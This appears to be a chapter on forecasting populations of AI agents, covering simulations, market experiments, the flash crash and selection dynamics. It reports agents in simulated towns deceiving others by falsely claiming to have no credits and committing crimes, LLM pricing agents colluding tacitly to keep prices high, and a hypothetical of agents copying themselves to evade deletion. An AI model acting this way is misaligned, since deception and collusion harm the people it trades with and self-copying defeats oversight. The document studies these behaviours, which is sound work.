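The economist Robert Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another. The Phillips curve is the standard example. If a government tries to lower unemployment by keeping inflation high, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and adjust wages and prices, so the old relation between inflation and unemployment no longer holds.

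*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) suggests that this *Lucas critique* is less of a problem for language-model agents, because they can reason about a new situation instead of following a fixed rule. For example, when Li and colleagues added a sentence about the COVID-19 emergency to the prompts in their simulated economy, unemployment among the households rose sharply. But a surrogate is itself a fixed rule, so replacing the agents with surrogates gives up the flexibility that made them less vulnerable to the critique. Itkin's surrogate has no input for a pandemic, so its households would have gone on working as before.

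For artificial agents, the problem extends beyond policy to how software presents information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read a description of the others' positions and chose to move forward, stay or move back, without being told to gather in one place. GPT-5.4 mini agents that read a short numerical summary lined up in all 12 runs in which their moves could bring them together. Those that read a histogram of the positions lined up in none of 24 runs. Claude agents, tested with larger steps, did the opposite, lining up in all 12 runs with the histogram and in none of the six with the summary.

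The histograms contained more detail than the summary, which might explain part of the difference. But relabelling a histogram without changing its numbers also altered GPT agents' choices, by about three times as much as repeating the same question did. A surrogate fitted with one description may therefore fail with another, even if the agents, their situation and the rules are the same.

A change of model can have a similar effect. *Shachi* (2025) reran the EconAgent economy with several language models and found that its economic indicators developed differently with each. Forecasters should fit a new surrogate whenever the rules, the prompt or the model changes, which takes little effort if a few thousand choices are enough. They cannot fit one for a model that does not exist yet, or for rules that nobody has written down.

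## Simulating thousands to billions of agents

A surrogate replaces a single agent, but the forecaster still has to work out what thousands of them do together. In the naming game, this could be done with one equation for each possible memory, because an agent that remembers five meetings has only 1,365 possible memories. An agent that remembered 20 would have more than a trillion. Agents that keep diaries, move around a town and vote on their own rules can be in more states than anyone could list. A simulation follows only the states that occur, so it is the usual method when agents have long memories, when location limits what they can do, or when their choices change the institutions and conditions they later respond to.

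### The steps of an agent-based model

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, simulated COVID-19 and employment among the 8.4 million residents of New York City. Their model illustrates the usual steps:

1. *State.* The modeller gives each agent the properties that matter, here age, sex, income, occupation, infection and employment.
2. *Rules.* These determine how an agent's state changes. Agents in New York choose whether to isolate and whether to work, and they can catch the virus.
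3. *Interaction.* Networks of households, workplaces and travel determine who can affect whom.
4. *Schedule.* The modeller decides when agents act and in what order, which matters if, for example, two of them want the same food.
5. *Calibration.* The modeller adjusts the unknown numbers until the simulation reproduces past data, here on infections and unemployment.
6. *Repeated runs.* Runs with different random numbers give a distribution of outcomes.

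In general, agent i's next state is

sᵢ(t + 1) = f(sᵢ(t), Mᵢ(t), e(t), θ),

where Mᵢ is what the agent receives from its contacts, e is the state of the environment and θ stands for the numbers to calibrate. A second rule updates the environment.

The rule for infection in New York is that an agent with n contacts, of whom I are infected and not isolating, catches the virus with probability

1 − e^(−βSI/n),

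where S is the agent's susceptibility and β here is the contact rate of the disease, not the majority force. With β = 0.5, S = 1 and two infectious contacts out of ten, the probability is 9.5%. If one of the two isolates, it falls to 4.9%.

But β = 0.25 with nobody isolating also gives 4.9%. Forecasters cannot distinguish a highly contagious virus among cautious people from a less contagious one among careless people using infection data alone. If everyone stops isolating, the risk roughly doubles in the first case and stays the same in the second. Chopra (2025), in *Large Population Models*, warns that several sets of parameters can fit the same data, and recommends estimating a probability for each set instead of choosing one. Every free parameter makes the problem worse. Forecasters of artificial agents can reduce it by measuring behaviour directly, which leaves fewer parameters to fit.

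### A test on the Austrian economy

A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a model can predict, because calibration adjusts the model to fit those data. A harder test is to forecast data not used to build the model. Poledna, Miess, Hommes and Rabitsch (2023) did this in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, using a model that represents the Austrian economy at a scale of one to one. They compared its forecasts with those of two standard kinds of model. Vector autoregressions predict each economic quantity from recent values of all the quantities in the model. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models derive the economy's path from the behaviour of households and firms that plan ahead and face random shocks. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) reports that the agent-based model's forecasts were competitive with those of both.

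This success does not show that the simulated people and firms behave realistically. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes a very different model of the same economy, in which firms form, compete and close. That model produced competitive forecasts with about 183,000 times fewer agent steps. The paper concludes that accuracy comes mainly from the input-output table, which records what each industry buys from the others, rather than from the behavioural rules. However, the two models also share a rule that firms combine labour, capital and materials in fixed proportions, and this rule may also contribute to the accuracy.

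*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. In a study covering 38 countries, its model had smaller errors than the earlier model from IIASA, Poledna's institute. The newer model had more realistic rules, but it also had more detailed data and more systematic calibration, so nobody can tell which change helped. All the models the paper compared forecast Austrian investment from 2015 to 2018 badly.

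An accurate GDP forecast therefore doesn't necessarily show that the rules for individual agents are right. Because of the Lucas critique, forecasters predicting the effect of a new policy have to test those rules separately.

### How a few answers can represent millions of agents

Asking a language model to decide for every New Yorker every week would take millions of queries. Chopra and colleagues instead divided the residents into *archetypes*, groups that share characteristics such as age, sex and income. They asked GPT-3.5 the same question three times for each archetype and treated the share of "yes" answers as a probability. Each member of the group then independently chose "yes" with that probability.

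One weekly decision for the whole city took about 400 queries. At three answers per archetype, that implies roughly 130 archetypes, each representing tens of thousands of people. Three answers can only give a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and more answers per archetype improved the results.

Chopra and colleagues calibrated three versions of the model and compared each version's forecasts with later data. The mean squared error for unemployment was 25 with archetypes, 41 with simple hand-written rules and 57 with 300 individually queried agents scaled up to the whole city. For infections, it was 95 with archetypes, 2,915 with the rules and 4,312 with the scaled-up agents. GPT-3.5 may have learned in training how the pandemic developed, which the researchers acknowledge as a risk and which could explain part of the archetypes' advantage. In a separate test, simulated employment moved in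 the same direction as the official figures in only three of the city's five boroughs.

AgentTorch, the software behind this model, also speeds up the simulation. Chopra reports that one run with 8.4 million agents takes five minutes instead of 50 hours. The software can also calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the result, so researchers can calibrate the model by adjusting the parameters directly towards a better fit instead of trying many combinations. Chopra calls such simulations Large Population Models. They still use archetypes, so their size comes from faster computing rather than more language model answers.

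*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulator of social media platforms, saves queries by leaving most agents idle at each step. One simulation had a million ordinary users and 196 prominent ones on X and ran for 60 three-minute steps. Each ordinary user had a 1% chance of acting at each step, which implies about 600,000 turns in total. More than half of these users never acted (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). The comparison with real data was far smaller, covering 198 posts that each involved 100 to 700 users. The simulated spread differed from the real spread by about 30%, and the simulated chains of reposts were too short.

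AgentSociety simulates a city in which agents travel, work and shop. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the simulation reaches more than 10,000 agents by distributing the language model's work over many machines and controlling the agents' behaviour more strictly.

Guan, He and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these simulations in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*. Their agents argued about a single statement, for instance that automation will cause mass unemployment. The agents shared 10,000 profiles taken from an international survey, so each profile served about 100,000 agents. For each topic, the model Gemini 2.0 Flash answered about 400,000 questions about how one person would respond to another's opinion. These covered less than 0.05% of the 900 million possible combinations of two profiles and two opinions. Guan and colleagues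 trained a small neural network on the answers and used it to fill in a table of all the combinations, so the simulation only had to look up each response.

| Simulation | Agents | Answers from the language model | Compared with | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTorch | 8.4 million | 300–400 per weekly decision | Infections and unemployment in New York | Mean squared error of 95 and 25 |
| OASIS | 1 million | About 600,000 turns | 198 real cascades | About 30% |
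| Guan and colleagues | 1 billion | About 400,000 per topic | The language model's own answers | 2.5–8.6 percentage points |

The last error, in the share of conversations that change someone's opinion, was 2.5 points for the best version of the network on whether humans will build a city on Mars, and 8.6 points for a version trained on the unemployment question. Guan and colleagues advise treating their results as hypotheses about real societies, not as evidence.

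Five runs with a billion agents differed by less than 0.01%. That precision is misleading because repeated runs measure only the effect of chance, not the effects of the agents' language or model. When the agents discussed short videos in French instead of Chinese, the share of conversations that changed an opinion fell from 30% to 25%. In a separate game about trust, the average amount that agents gave one another depended on the model.

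All these projects use agents to represent people, but their shortcuts may work better for artificial populations, because copies of one model can share a response function, unlike the New Yorkers grouped into one archetype. When a comment on a simulated Reddit began with one dislike, OASIS agents tended to add more dislikes, while people tended to correct it. This difference would also matter to anyone forecasting a platform full of agents.

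### Artificial towns run by different models

Unlike these projects, Emergence AI's virtual towns are experiments on artificial societies in their own right. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of models. The agents had more than 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. For example, they had to go to the town hall to vote. A proposal with 70% support could change the rules, redistribute resources or delete an agent. Agents also died if they ran out of energy. Every town had the same rules against theft, violence and arson.

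| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Voting | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes, 98% in favour | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate | Rose throughout | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Little | Many before the collapse | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | None | Few | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | More than any other town | Rose, then levelled off | 12 |

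The company ran each set-up several times and reports the same broad outcome each time, but the published figures come from one representative run per town. By the usual 95% standard, one collapse in one run is consistent with any probability of collapse above 5%, because an outcome with a 5% probability still occurs in one run out of 20 on average. Five collapses in five runs would raise that lower limit to 55%, and 59 in 59 would raise it to 95%. Even then, the estimate would apply only to towns with the same ten roles and the same rules.

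Akkil and colleagues say that the results do not rank the models, partly because they used cheaper versions instead of each company's best. Angelo (2026) nevertheless presented the results as a ranking in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. The order also depends on the measure. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, nearly all by agents that asked for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

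The mixed town suggests that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a town of their own, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues also report that Claude agents, which committed no crimes in their own town, committed some in the mixed one, but only three in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Agents running the same model also differed greatly. One Gemini agent committed 114 crimes and another committed three. With so few agents per model, one unusual agent can determine the result.

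The researchers also suggest that an operator might predict a town's fate from its first week, because the towns had clearly diverged by then. Such a prediction would be very useful, but the Grok town was already dead by day four, so its first week included the outcome. A fair test would be to predict the fate of new towns while they are still functioning.

### When the prompt decides the outcome

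*TerraLingua* (2026) simulates a world of agents that need food to survive. It provides better evidence on what causes a collapse because its developers changed the conditions systematically. Each run began with 20 agents, all using the same DeepSeek model, on a 50-by-50 grid. Agents lived for at most 100 steps and could share or steal energy, have offspring and leave written notes for others. The developers tested eight conditions with five runs each, and stopped a run after 3,000 steps or when the last agent died.

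| Condition | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, minimal guidance | 1,671 |
| No guidance beyond the rules of the world | 1,590 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 |
| Last 20 steps and plentiful food | 419 |
| Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 |

Prompting the agents to be creative cut survival by more than 90%. They wrote many notes but hardly looked for food or reproduced, so most of these populations lasted about one lifetime. The instructions caused this collapse, but a forecaster who saw only this condition might conclude that such societies are inherently unstable.

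Populations with long memories survived for a shorter time on average when food was plentiful, and their agents were more aggressive and territorial. The developers suggest that scarcity makes cooperation more valuable. However, survival varied widely between runs, and five runs per condition are too few to establish whether plentiful food shortens survival. The difference between 1,671 and 108 steps is much less likely to be due to chance.

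Notes remained after the agents who wrote them died, which gave the population a form of collective memory. When agents could not read the notes, altruism was less common and the population split into more groups, but it survived longest. The developers think it lasted longest because the agents had less information to process. Cooperation and survival need separate forecasts because a change that improves one can reduce the other.

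### Plausible results that nobody has tested

The million-agent run of OASIS compared four true news stories with four false versions, and the false versions led to more related posts on every topic. This result seems believable, but Yang and colleagues invented the false stories for the experiment, so there is no record of real users' responses to compare it with. The 30% error from the smaller test doesn't show how accurate this result is either, because that test measured how individual posts spread, not whether false stories lead to more posts than true ones.

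Simulations of this size also produce more text than anyone can read, so researchers often use another language model to interpret it. Akkil and colleagues checked how reliable this was by comparing a model's accusations of deception with the towns' records of credits, votes and actions. In the mixed town, the records confirmed only 12 of 28 accusations, while seven were wrong and nine could not be checked. Some of the agents accused of inventing crimes had reported real thefts and fires.

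## Predicting markets and games among artificial agents

In a market or a game, the forecaster often knows what each agent would gain from every combination of choices. Sometimes this knowledge is enough to predict the outcome without measuring or simulating any agent.

### Equilibrium as a forecast

Suppose 900 agents use two identical servers, and each server slows down as more agents use it. If 500 agents use one and 400 use the other, an agent on the busier server gains by switching. An even split of 450 each is a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The forecast is that the population will end up there, because at any other split some agent has a reason to move.

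This argument uses only the payoffs, so it also works for agents that nobody has built yet. It assumes that the agents pursue those payoffs, can find out what pays and have time to adjust. It helps little when a game has several equilibria. In the naming game, for example, agreement on Q and agreement on M are both equilibria with the same payoffs, so nobody can predict from the payoffs which letter a group will adopt.

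### Planning around a crowd

Equilibrium is harder to calculate when agents plan ahead, because the best plan depends on how crowded each option will be later, which depends on everyone else's plans. In the 2000s, two groups of mathematicians independently developed a solution called the *mean-field game*, in which each agent responds to the crowd as a whole and is too small to affect it. One group was Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and the other was Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines.

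Suppose 900 agents must each run one job on a shared computer within three hours. A job costs 1 cent for every ten jobs in the same hour, and each hour of delay costs an agent 10 cents. Let nₜ be the number of jobs in hour t, and let Vₜ be the lowest cost that an agent still waiting at the start of hour t can expect. The first equation gives the agent's best plan:

Vₜ = min(nₜ/10, 10 + Vₜ₊₁).

The agent either runs its job now or pays 10 cents to wait. In the last hour it has to run the job, so V₃ = n₃/10, and the forecaster works backwards from there. The second equation moves the crowd forward:

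Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − nₜ,

where Rₜ is the number of agents still waiting. It starts at 900 and has to reach zero after the third hour.

Both equations hold when the total cost is the same in every hour, so that n₁/10 = 10 + n₂/10 = 20 + n₃/10. With 900 jobs, 400 run in the first hour, 300 in the second and 200 in the third, and every agent pays 40 cents. Continuous-time models also pair two equations, a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for the plan and a Fokker–Planck equation for the crowd.

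The forecaster also needs to know who owns the agents. An operator who controlled all 900 could run 350, 300 and 250 jobs instead, which would lower the average cost to 39.4 cents. Agents with separate owners would not keep to that schedule, because those assigned to the third hour would pay 45 cents and could save by moving to the first.

Repeated substitution, which solved the equation for the majority force, fails here. If each agent expects 300 jobs in every hour, the first hour looks cheapest, so all 900 choose it and pay 90 cents. If they then expect the first hour to be just as crowded again, they all move to the second. A forecaster can avoid this by changing the plans of only a few agents at each step of the calculation, but nothing similar stops real agents that reason alike from all switching at once.

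### Why identical reasoning can defeat itself

The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang studied this difficulty in 1997 with the *minority game*. An odd number of agents, N, repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. If an argument convinces everyone to choose the same side, everyone loses.

Each agent sees which side won in each of the last M rounds, so there are 2ᴹ possible histories. It has a few fixed rules, drawn at random, that each give a choice for every history, and it follows the rule that would have won most often so far. How much the numbers on each side fluctuate depends mainly on the ratio of available information to agents,

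α = 2ᴹ/N.

If 101 agents chose sides by tossing coins, the number on one side would have a standard deviation of about 5. Agents that remember two rounds have an α of 0.04 and do worse than coin tosses, because they have so few different ways to respond that many switch sides together. With a memory of five rounds, α is 0.32, close to the value of about 0.34 at which the swings are smallest for agents with two rules each. The agents' rules then differ enough for their choices to partly offset one another. With a memory of ten rounds, α is about 10, and any one history comes up so rarely that the agents learn little from it and do about as well as coin tosses.

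The figure of 0.34 does not apply to language models, because they do not choose between fixed random rules. But adding copies of one model without adding variety may well have the same effect as a low α, since the copies tend to make the same choices. Randomness can help, because if each of the 900 agents chose the first hour with probability 4/9, the second with 3/9 and the third with 2/9, the number in the first hour would usually stay within about 15 of 400.

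### When trading rules matter more than intelligence

Economists often predict prices from the point where supply equals demand, and this forecast may not depend on clever traders. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random offers, except that buyers could not pay more than the good was worth to them and sellers could not accept less than their cost. The programs traded in a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. They realised close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, a share known as *efficiency*.

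Much of the market's efficiency comes from the restriction that traders cannot trade at a loss. Every trade therefore benefits both sides, and the buyers who value the good most can make the highest bids, so they are the most likely to trade. Critics object that this restriction describes the traders, not the market, and that prices in such simulations do not really converge to the equilibrium. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the original results but shows that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules.

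Language models can do much worse than random traders. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran double auctions with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, modelled on a classic experiment with people. Each agent knew only its own price limit, which was between $0.75 and $3.25. Supply equalled demand at a price of $2.00 and six trades per round.

None of the three models fully reached this equilibrium in five rounds. GPT-5.4 agents made only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round on average, with an efficiency of 36% to 67%. They improved their offers one cent at a time, and the round often ended before a buyer and a seller agreed on a price. Random traders change their offers by larger amounts and do not hold out for a better price. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, with efficiency rising from 79% to 91%, but in the last round its prices still varied around the equilibrium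 about three times as much as the human traders' prices. More turns might have allowed more trades, so the experiment shows slow convergence rather than permanent failure.

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four buyers and four sellers trade under five sets of rules, with the same agents and payoffs each time. In a *call market*, all agents submit sealed offers and a computer matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In a posted-price market, one side sets fixed prices and the other accepts or declines. In bilateral bargaining, random pairs make one proposal each.

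| Efficiency (%) | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92 | 98 | 64 | 100 | 89 |
| Double auction | 80 | 89 | 81 | 35 | 72 |
| Sellers post prices | 68 | 75 | 55 | 68 | 67 |
| Buyers post prices | 68 | 86 | 51 | 60 | 66 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54 | 57 | 33 | 81 | 56 |

The averages differ by up to 32 percentage points across the five sets of rules and by up to 24 across the four models, so the rules mattered somewhat more than the choice of model. Neither alone is enough for a forecast, since Gemini agents were the best in the call market and by far the worst in the double auction. The rules also determined who benefited. Buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers posted prices but only 14% when buyers did, because the side that set prices tended to choose ones that favoured the other side.

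### Pricing agents that learn not to compete

In the markets above, a forecaster can at least calculate a single competitive price. When the same few sellers meet repeatedly, theory allows many prices. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello (2020) studied such a market, in which seller i sells the quantity

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)]

at price pᵢ. The sum covers all sellers, and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1.

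*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used this market with four sellers. If they met only once, the equilibrium price would be 1.33, and each would earn 0.082. If all four charged 2.05, the price a monopolist would choose, each would earn 0.201. But a seller that cut its price to about 1.60 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn about 0.355, so the high price is not an equilibrium in a single meeting.

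A price of 2.05 can become an equilibrium when the sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose they all return to 1.33 for good after any price cut. A seller that cuts its price gains 0.154 once and then loses 0.119 in every later period. Staying at 2.05 is better if a seller values the next period's profit at least 56% as much as this period's. The same reasoning supports many prices between 1.33 and 2.05, so the forecaster has to find out which of them the agents will reach.

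The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied used *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the long-run profit from each possible price by trial and error. They reached prices well above the competitive level without communicating, a result known as *algorithmic collusion*. They learned to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually returning to the high price.

Language models do much the same without any such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of cooperation. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Agents whose prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor increases sales charged 1.69 on average. Agents whose prompt instead repeated the importance of profit charged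 substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents with this second prompt charged 1.79 on average.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Those agents then set higher prices, so concern about price wars is at least part of the cause. In another test, telling agents to prefer earlier profits left the average price almost unchanged, at 1.685 instead of 1.689, although in theory sellers that care less about the future should compete harder. The agents also wrote about price wars more often in their plans. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that changing an agent's stated goal will change its behaviour as an equilibrium calculation implies.

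Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them, without agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents did this when choosing how much of several products to supply.

### What happens when sellers use different models

Competing businesses may well use different models. Lee combined cheap models from four companies in groups of four sellers, with each model set to the minimum reasoning its company allowed. Groups of Claude agents obtained 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist could make, Gemini groups 72% and DeepSeek groups 24%. GPT groups obtained none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

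Mixing the models did not reliably restore competition. Markets with Gemini agents had higher profits than expected from the single-model markets, because those agents started with high prices and the others followed. Markets with Claude agents had lower profits than expected. Only the market with one agent of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT agents among the four were enough to keep prices from settling.

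DeepSeek agents earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT agents. The sellers that raised prices did not gain the most from doing so, because the other agents charged a few cents less than the Gemini agents and took some of their customers. Predicting the market price is therefore a separate task from predicting each seller's profit.

### Whether collusion carries over to real markets

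Q-learning programs are hard to use in real businesses because they need a long and costly training period, during which competitors can exploit them. Some economists also argue that the programs charge high prices only because they have not explored enough alternatives, not because they have learned to cooperate. Language models do not need this training, so they avoid the first problem.

The second objection is harder to dismiss. Struski and colleagues note that their traders often missed the competitive price in an auction, so a high price alone does not show that agents are colluding. Fish and colleagues have better evidence than the price level, because their agents responded to each other's price cuts, and the planted sentence about price wars raised prices. But their main experiment had two sellers and stable demand, and collusion is generally harder with more sellers.

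Evidence from real businesses shows that pricing software can raise prices. Lee describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. We would expect this if the programs learned not to undercut each other. However, the programs were not language models, and we cannot tell from higher margins what they learned. The laboratory results are good evidence that collusion can happen without instructions to collude, but they cannot be used to predict how much prices would rise in a particular industry.

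### Agents that shop and bargain for people

Buyers will use agents too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or contractors among 300 businesses, which also had agents. A customer gained only if the order included every required item and feature, such as outdoor seating, and gained more when the price was lower.

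When the search tool gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came very close to the best possible result for customers. They did less well with ordinary search, and longer lists of results led to worse outcomes. In the restaurant market, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

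The agents also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that being first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Businesses selling to these agents would therefore gain more by answering faster than by improving price or quality, whereas a forecast based on payoffs would predict competition on price and quality. The experiment did not test whether businesses would discover this, because neither side learned from earlier sales. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

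*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares agents with people in markets where sellers know more than buyers. The agents generally took part more often than people did, but their trade was much more concentrated among a few sellers. A forecast could therefore be right about the total number of trades without showing that most sellers have no customers.

In a more recent experiment with real goods, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who could not intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, in the market whose deals the employees carried out. The researchers also ran markets in which each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on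 average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of only $12.

The employees did not seem to notice, rating deals by the two models as almost equally fair (on average, 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale. A forecaster would have needed to know which model each person had to predict who would get the better deal, and customer complaints might not have revealed a mistake.

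### How fast feedback caused the flash crash

Automated traders can also move a market far from equilibrium before anyone intervenes. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

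High-frequency traders, which use programs to buy and resell very quickly, first bought many of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, which led the selling program to sell more. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value.

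A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can sustain itself. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, including the first sale. Each sale by the program then adds k contracts to the trading volume, so the program sells 0.09k more contracts in the next minute. If k is greater than about 11, each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one other, and the selling grows even if no other investor wants to sell.

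The exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45 pm, and the price then stabilised and began to recover. By 3:08 pm it had almost returned to its earlier level. A forecast that the sale would have little effect on the price would therefore have been badly wrong at 2:45, although it would have been right by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days. A forecaster who had measured these traders beforehand would have described them correctly but could still have missed the crash, which depended on how they interacted with the selling program. The size of their positions might have served as a warning. Over the four days, high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the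 75,000 the program was selling.

### Choosing between equilibrium, learning and measurement

A forecaster can begin with the equilibrium, because it needs only the payoffs and the rules. The choice of method then depends on four questions:

1. *Is there only one equilibrium, and do agents have the time and incentive to reach it?* If so, the equilibrium is a reasonable forecast of where the population will settle, though not of the path it takes.
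2. *Are there several equilibria, or could agents overshoot?* The forecaster then needs to model how agents adjust from one round to the next, as with repeated pricing, the shared computer or the flash crash.
3. *Do the agents already exist?* If so, measurements taken under the actual trading rules should take priority over the equilibrium in a short-run forecast.
4. *Will the agents or the rules change before the forecast date?* If so, the equilibrium may be more useful than the measurements, provided that the forecaster still knows the payoffs.

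When nobody can test the agents yet, a forecaster has to rely on equilibrium analysis and assumptions about how they learn. If these allow more than one outcome, the forecast should include all of them.

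## Predicting how selection changes a population of agents

*Selection* is a change in the make-up of a population because some types leave more copies than others. People copy the agents that do well and drop the others, so a forecaster can measure every type of agent correctly and still be wrong later. Suppose 99% of shopping agents accept the first offer they receive and 1% compare prices. If owners notice that the agents that compare prices save money and switch to them, the market will change even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

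### The replicator equation

In a large population with several types of agent, the share of each type changes according to the *replicator equation*:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of agents of type i, t is time in rounds of copying, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The *fitness* fᵢ is the number of copies an agent of type i gains per round, minus deletions, and f̄ is the average fitness of all agents. A type's share grows if its fitness is above average, whether or not its agents do their jobs well.

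Suppose a type starts at 1% of the population and multiplies 1% faster per round than the rest. Its ratio to the rest starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each round. After 100 rounds the type is still below 3% of the population and easy to overlook. After 500 rounds the ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰/99 = 1.46, so the type makes up 1.46/2.46, or about 59%, of the population.

Small errors in measuring fitness therefore greatly change the prediction. With an advantage of 0.5% instead of 1%, the type would reach only 11% after 500 rounds, and with 2% it would reach 99.5%. The time this takes also depends on how often copying happens. 500 rounds take more than 40 years if users reconsider their agents once a month, but three weeks if a program replaces agents every hour.

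The equation also gives the change in any average trait. If zᵢ is the amount of the trait in type i, the average z̄ changes at the rate

dz̄/dt = Σ xᵢzᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

which is the covariance between the trait and fitness. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. If copying itself alters the trait, the forecaster has to add the average alteration. Neither equation can predict a type that does not exist yet.

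### Who selects, and what they reward

To estimate fitness, a forecaster needs to know who decides which agents to copy. Users tend to keep agents that get them good results cheaply. Developers choose which models to release and build on, based on test scores, safety checks and sales. Investors decide which developers can afford to train another model, and mostly fund those they expect to be profitable.

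These selectors can work against one another. For example, a company may select for docility while platforms select for engagement and attackers for offensive ability. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make this point, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

Software can also do the copying. Boudry describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests it. Agents that do better on the tests are more likely to produce further versions. People chose those tests and so still decide what counts as success. If agents copied themselves onto any computer they could reach, success would instead depend on finding resources and avoiding deletion.

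### How selection changes a trait that nobody rewards

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts (their standing instructions). Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer. In one market, each wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones. A language model wrote the new agents' prompts by rewording those of the five most profitable survivors.

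| Average over ten runs | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

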